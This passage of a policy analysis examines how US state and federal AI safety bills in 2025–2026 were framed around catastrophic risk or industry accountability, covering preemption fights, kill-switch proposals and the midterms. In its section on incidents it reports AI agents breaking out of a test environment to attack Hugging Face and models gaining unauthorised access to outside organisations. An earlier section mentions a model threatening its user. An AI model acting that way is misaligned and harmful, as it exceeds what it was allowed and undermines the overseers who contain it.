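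The audits also check a company's compliance against its own safety framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains in *Show Your Work* (2026), so they are less demanding than the word "audit" may suggest. The law takes effect in 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later.

### Did child safety win Republican votes, and did the White House lose them?

| | Utah HB 286 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
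|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's party | Republican | Democratic | Democratic |
| Lead frame | Child safety and accountability | Catastrophic risk in the act; accountability in Bores's campaign | Catastrophic risk, with transparency and accountability |
| Main duties | Public safety and child protection plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Safety plans and incident reports | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, annual audits from 2028 |
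| Opponents | White House, TechNet, Abundance Institute | Leading the Future, which campaigned against Bores | Computer & Communications Industry Association, over audits; five senators |
| Outcome | Passed committee 8–0; died in the House without a floor vote | Signed in December 2025, then amended; Bores lost his primary | Passed 52–5 and 110–0; signed in July 2026 |

Every Republican who voted on Utah's HB 286 in committee supported it, but the committee never considered a version without the child protection plan, so the vote cannot show how much support the plan added. The Illinois votes suggest that a bill does not need such a plan to win Republican support. Dozens of Republicans there supported a bill whose sponsor talked about catastrophe, as all ten Republicans in California's Senate had done with SB 53.

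Child safety wasn't always enough by itself, either. Fiefia had a second bill in the same session, HB 438, which covered only companion chatbots and not frontier safety plans. It required operators to remind minors that they were talking to a machine and to block content encouraging self-harm. The House passed it 68–1, but it failed 12–15 in the Senate, according to the Better Utah Institute. Cullimore, the majority leader who had received the White House memo about HB 286, was its Senate floor sponsor.

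HB 438 is the best available comparison for judging the effect of the White House's opposition. The House passed it on 20 February, eight days after the memo, while HB 286 stayed on hold. The same Republican sponsored both bills and made the same appeal to the same representatives to protect children. The memo named only HB 286. Schultz said the House would "for sure" go ahead with HB 438, the chatbot bill, and that he understood the administration's concerns about HB 286. This is consistent with the president's position outweighing child safety. But the bills also differed in substance, and a representative who wanted to regulate chatbots and leave frontier models to Congress could have treated them differently even without the memo.

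AI bills stalled in other Republican states too. Florida's House Speaker refused to bring up an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis and said he shared the White House's view of state laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The bill included parental controls for children using AI. AP reports that AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri also stalled because of the administration's resistance.

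This opposition may not have worked purely as a cue. Trump's executive order had also threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money, so a Utah Republican could have thought HB 286 was a good bill but not worth the risk. Melissa McKay, a child-safety advocate who supported the bill, thought the memo had worked by creating "confusion and conflicting opinions", which is closer to a cue. Without a floor vote or interviews with the representatives, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

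Illinois Republicans knew about the same executive order but still voted for SB 315. They had less at stake than Utah Republicans because their votes did not decide whether Illinois defied the president. Democrats had enough seats to pass the bill without them. In Utah, Republicans controlled both chambers, so they would have been responsible for defying him if HB 286 had passed.

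## How have the two descriptions fared in Congress?

Congress had not passed a frontier safety law by early December 2026, so the evidence comes from hearings, drafts, negotiations and one lopsided vote. It shows which politicians found each description useful, and how that changed over three years. In 2023 the head of an AI company warned of great harm to the world as he asked for a licensing agency. In 2025 senators defended state AI laws by talking about children, artists and the power of large technology companies. By November 2026 Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had tried to suspend those state laws, hoped for an agreement with Democrats on catastrophic risk.

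### From licensing to the moratorium vote

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. The subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. He and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing system that September, but Congress never enacted it. Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership.

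The main fight in 2025 was over whether states could regulate AI. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving some federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) describes the vote as a rejection of broad federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

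Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was most responsible for that result. Her state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She briefly accepted a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and made exceptions for child safety and artists' likenesses, then abandoned it because it could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Seventeen Republican governors had also objected that Congress was taking away their states' right to protect their citizens.

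Catastrophic risk played a small part in this debate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had opposed the moratorium in the New York Times and described a test in which a model threatened its user, but the senators who led the opposition mostly talked about harms that voters already knew. Presenting regulation as a way to hold the industry accountable was enough to unite Republicans who distrusted technology companies with Democrats who wanted more regulation.

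Senators agreed less than the tally suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once his deal with Blackburn had collapsed, and its other supporters had no reason to vote to keep a provision that was going to be removed anyway. The moratorium would also have taken power from the states without giving the public any federal protection in return. A senator could reject that and still accept preemption as part of a law that regulated AI developers, the exchange that members of both parties tried to arrange in 2026.

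### What the sponsors said in 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious attempt on 4 June, when they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it used the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 but had much tougher enforcement. Licensed auditors would have checked large developers every six months, and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate how companies build AI models. The audit and disclosure duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

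Seven weeks later the two sponsors turned the part on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* compares several proposals from other members.

| Proposal | Sponsors | How they described it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | A federal framework that promotes innovation and protects people from emerging risks | Safety plans and audits; a three-year freeze on state laws about model development |
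| FRONTIER Act (July) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Protection from catastrophic risk under one national standard | Safety plans, audits and incident reports; power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | A shutdown requirement for systems that can cause catastrophic harm | Companies must be able to shut systems down; the government could order them to |
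| Senate talks (September) | John Thune (R), Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Oversight of the greatest risks without losing the AI race | A duty to take reasonable precautions, with government testing |
| Superintelligence ban (announced September) | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (D) | A ban on AI too powerful for humans to control | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development |
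| National AI Charter Act (outline, October) | Pramila Jayapal (D) | Public permission to operate, on the model of bank licensing | Charters, union and public-interest seats on boards, limits on what AI companies can own |

All four proposals with Republican sponsors focus on severe dangers or at least lead with them. Jayapal's proposal is the purest example of the industry-regulation frame. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) quotes her saying that "if you want to be an AI company" in the United States, "you have to obtain a public charter". She announced it without a Republican partner, but that may have little to do with the framing. The proposal would put union representatives on company boards, which few Republicans would vote for however it was described.

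Talk of catastrophe does not by itself attract Republicans. Sanders and Casar have the most alarming description, defining superintelligence in their summary as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that is capable enough to dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. They announced their plan without a Republican partner. The bipartisan proposals all combine a severe danger with a remedy that leaves most of the industry alone.

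The FRONTIER Act's sponsors combined the two descriptions in the launch statement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In it, Trahan promises to protect the public from catastrophic risks "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Her fellow Democrat Scott Peters called the act a targeted bill that would replace a "fifty-state patchwork", a phrase more common among the industry's lobbyists.

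In November Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a strict bipartisan bill, the American AI Security Act, which would send new models to the National Security Agency for a review of up to 60 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. In practice this is close to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023, but the sponsors present it as a national security measure and assign the reviews to an intelligence agency. The House sent the bill to its Intelligence Committee as well as to Energy and Commerce, so members who deal with foreign threats will help consider it.

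### Two kill switches

The AI Kill Switch Act gained urgency from an event it might not cover. Lieu and Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down any system that cost more than $100 million to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

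However, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to other people, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so a legislator who voted for the bill to prevent another such attack might be disappointed. The FRONTIER Act is broader on this point. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, lists four events that are "critical safety incidents" under that act and notes that three of them need not involve any harm.

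A similar bill in the Senate divided two Republicans. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked his colleagues on 16 September to speed up his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. He warned that a model that kept improving itself could escape human control. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, which was enough under Senate rules to stop the request. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Paul asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis".

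Paul emphasized the burden of regulation, but he didn't dismiss the danger. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. They disagreed about how many ordinary products a rule meant to prevent catastrophe might cover. The Lieu–Moran thresholds would largely address Paul's concern, because hardly any medical software cost $100 million to train. There was no vote, so the episode doesn't show how many senators supported Kennedy.

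### Why "catastrophic risk" can suit members who dislike regulation

A law about catastrophic risk can be much narrower than a law about AI in general. It needs to cover only the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe, and it leaves hiring software, medical tools and most chatbots to other laws. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wrote this limit into the bill. According to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a new Commerce Department official could raise the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending so that they reach the developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk". Raising the thresholds can only reduce the number of companies the law covers.

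The same limit makes preemption easier to negotiate. Congress can displace state law in two main ways: a federal floor overrides only weaker state rules, while a ceiling also overrides stricter ones. For example, California generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours. If the federal deadline were a floor, it would replace California's, but a state could still require reports within 48 hours. If it were a ceiling, it would override the 48-hour rule too. Developers want a ceiling so that they have one set of rules to follow, whereas most safety groups want a floor.

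A federal ceiling on all state AI laws would revive the coalition that defeated the moratorium, because states would lose their rules on children and artists. States would lose much less under a ceiling confined to catastrophic risk. Republicans who want uniform rules can accept some limits on the largest developers to get them, and Democrats who want binding safety duties can give up some state authority, without either side having to settle the rest of AI policy first.

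The June draft would have displaced too many state laws for this trade to work. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), it covered laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, whatever harm those laws addressed. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft could not serve "as the basis for productive dialogue". The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, also opposed the preemption clause. Two technology trade associations supported the draft, and Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The bill thus faced the capture accusation even though its frontier section required unusually strict audits.

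There was resistance from the right too. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The article also reported that the draft would displace a California law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. That law has more to do with copyright and privacy than with mass casualties.

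The sponsors then narrowed the clause. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep state laws that protect minors and state rules for businesses and people who use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

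The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because of preemption but supported the July bill. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* says that the July bill's narrower preemption clause answered the group's central concern. Trahan has an interest in saying so, but the shift is useful evidence about framing because both versions aimed to address catastrophic risk, and the group changed sides when the text changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, was less satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill still displaced state safeguards and gave whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation.

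In November, after his party had lost both chambers, Cruz said he hoped the next Congress would see "Republicans and Democrats finding common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. Cruz wrote the Senate's moratorium, so his remark supports the view that the phrase "catastrophic risk" can appeal to people who dislike regulation. He may also have been setting a limit on what he would accept. Democrats were preparing bills on data centres, workers and consumers, and agreeing to discuss catastrophic risk gives a Republican a reason to leave those subjects out.

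In 2024 Lofgren objected that SB 1047 neglected present harms. A Republican may now prefer a bill on catastrophic risk because it doesn't address those harms. Cruz's November remark was brief and he offered no bill text, so it is too early to say how strict a law he has in mind.

### The White House and the Senate talks

Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, introduced an AI bill together in 2023, and in September 2026 they were revising it with Cruz. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a version that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Senior Republicans were therefore discussing a national duty similar to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which California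 dropped when it wrote SB 53.

Thune defended the idea by appealing to both catastrophic risk and competition, saying Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming the country's "ability to stay ahead in the AI race". The negotiators also wanted to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, and were considering whether the government should have to go through a federal court to block a model. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable", so the duty could have been anything from a formality to a serious constraint.

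On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development and other AI executives agreed, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also said that existing powers were enough to deal with technology companies, which Reuters took to suggest that he would not sign new rules.

In another post that day, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His adviser David Sacks had said almost the opposite when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. The industry-regulation frame is loose enough to include both arguments, even though a rule can't both ruin Anthropic and enrich it. Since both lead to the same conclusion, a legislator who opposes regulation can use whichever suits the audience.

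The administration took some steps to address AI risks. Trump's executive order of 2 June directed agencies to set up a system in which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order stated explicitly that this did not authorise compulsory licensing. In late September Trump and six executives, including Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary, though it left room for later regulation, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

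Those measures gave Republicans another way to respond to warnings about catastrophe. They could agree that the largest developers needed outside checks but say that companies were already arranging them. According to AP, the White House's March legislative framework asked Congress to prioritize protecting children, limiting electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating people about AI, but not catastrophic risk. Concerns about children and intellectual property had earlier helped to defeat the moratorium.

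The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar both expected no committee action before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated because "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had all accepted that the bill should address severe risks, but agreeing on a description of the problem did not settle what companies would have to do.

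Electoral politics was another obstacle. In June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* had reported that many Democrats would rather wait until after the election, when they could claim more of the credit. Hawley and other Republican critics of technology companies did not want to give AI developers anything that looked like a victory. A better description of the bill would not have removed either motive. The House also had only one week of September left before its break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

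### The September letter

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's two party leaders about the framework then under discussion, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The groups had often worked on different problems. They included AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the children's media group Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

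They used both frames. They wrote that advanced AI presented "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". In their account, the danger was catastrophe, and it had not been dealt with because companies were free to regulate themselves. Combining the frames avoids a weakness of each, since a warning about extinction leaves open which institution should act, and a complaint about technology companies can be hard to distinguish from other complaints about them.

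The signatories' main request was for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. This would go further than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, where each developer writes its own safety plan. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet this request, because the new Commerce official would set minimum requirements for those plans. The signatories also asked for compulsory independent evaluations and federal minimum standards that states could exceed.

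The letter placed extra safety rules for children's chatbots near the end, among measures that deserved attention but were not part of the minimum. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed it even though it put catastrophic risk first. Critics of the catastrophic-risk frame fear that it pushes present harms aside, but these groups evidently did not share that fear or accepted the trade-off. They may have cared most about the demand for a federal floor, since both Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies had already campaigned against preemption.

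Signing a letter also takes little effort, and nobody can tell whether this one influenced senators. The talks had stalled less than two weeks later. But the letter does show that organised groups, unlike most survey respondents, can accept both the catastrophe and accountability descriptions and agree on a remedy.

### The incidents

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 could explain the new interest in catastrophic risk better than framing does. The OpenAI attack on Hugging Face came in July, as did Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The executives then called for a slowdown, and AI companies' shares fell around the world.

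Judging by the dates, the attack on Hugging Face can't explain why Obernolte and Trahan chose to legislate about catastrophe, though it may explain why others became interested. The two members were already using a precise definition of catastrophic risk on 4 June, well before the attack. ARI reports that they presented the FRONTIER Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so they must have written the text before then.

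Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported both the June draft and the July bill. In June, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, she said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws. In July, she pointed to an AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that week, and called for transparency and accountability. The incident changed her argument, which moved in seven weeks from the burden frame to something close to the catastrophic-risk frame, but it didn't change her position because she was already a supporter.

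Two other members, Gottheimer and Lawler, cited the Hugging Face incident when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. The bill would have a federal standards agency develop ways to track and control AI agents. In November the founders of a new House caucus on AI safety named both companies' incidents as reasons for creating it. This fits how Engagious's focus groups reacted to the Hugging Face attack. A real incident also helps legislators who are wary of regulation, because they can cite it without having to defend a prediction.

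The effect of the resignation is harder to judge. News of the Senate negotiations appeared in the same week, so Coxon's warning could not have started them, although it may have made a public deal easier to defend. The executives' appeals could have helped or hurt the case for regulation. They showed that the people with most to lose from regulation took the danger seriously, but they also let Trump shift the discussion to the industry's motives.

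None of these events was enough to produce a law that autumn. The Senate talks stalled after September's warnings, which suggests that Republicans needed more than alarming news. Preemption, the president's opposition and the approaching election were still obstacles.

### What the midterms changed

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers, with majorities of 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports one exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. This does not necessarily mean that they were voting for AI safety legislation.

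The question combined two subjects, though. Data centres raise electricity bills and use land and water, and voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. Someone angry about a power bill and someone afraid of extinction would have given the pollster the same answer. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, strongly favours AI regulation but ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing against Republicans. Democrats therefore won control of the agenda without knowing which AI problem their voters had in mind.

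Republican votes will still matter. If every Democrat supports a bill, it needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the prolonged debate usually used to block bills in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get 60 votes but is unlikely to get a two-thirds majority at present levels of concern, unless its sponsors weaken it until it does little.

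The catastrophic-risk frame is useful in the new Congress because Democrats need Republican votes, and Republican senators such as Cruz and Thune have accepted that description. It may also divide the Democrats. Chuck Schumer's spokeswoman promised a comprehensive bill on risks to "our national security, workers, and consumers", and Senator John Hickenlooper wanted "clear rules of the road to hold AI companies accountable". Each subject that Democrats add could win support in their own party but lose Republican support.

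### The position in December 2026

On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act in which the bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

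A floor would satisfy much of the September coalition, and Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a ceiling. But a floor would remove the single national standard that Obernolte and other Republicans had offered as a reason to support the bill. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law is "more protective", which would be difficult if, for instance, it set a shorter reporting deadline but a smaller fine. By late November, no published text had followed Trahan's summary.

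The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus began on the same day. Its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, who also sponsored the Kill Switch Act. In Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), they warn of "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control over advanced systems", and promise expert briefings for members after serious incidents. Moran said that Congress did not have to choose between innovation and safety. Beyer's statement about not waiting for "a major catastrophe" used almost the same words as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047.

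Smalley (2026) notes in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Including the co-chairs, eight of the 29 are Republicans. Three of the Republicans represent Utah, where the state legislature had let Fiefia's bill die after the White House objected. The Democrats include Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who both opposed SB 1047. Joining the caucus doesn't commit them to any particular law, and they may have objected more to SB 1047's liability rules than to its subject, but neither now seems to consider catastrophic risk too speculative for Congress to discuss.

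The caucus's members also want very different policies. Casar, a founding member, wants to ban superintelligence, while Obernolte, also a founding member, wanted to limit state laws. Whitesides complained that the debate in Washington offered a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI. They can all describe the problem as catastrophic risk and still vote against one another's bills.

Congress had not agreed on a remedy by 4 December, when AP listed federal safety standards, independent evaluations, incident reporting and kill switches among the leading ideas. Lieu still hoped to pass his kill switch bill before the old Congress ended in January. Sanders told the Senate that week that AI development should count as a national emergency, while a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear weapons. Members had not decided whether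 federal law should displace state law, and senators had not decided whether AI needed a new committee. Cruz, who would lose influence if the Senate created one, said the idea "makes no sense".
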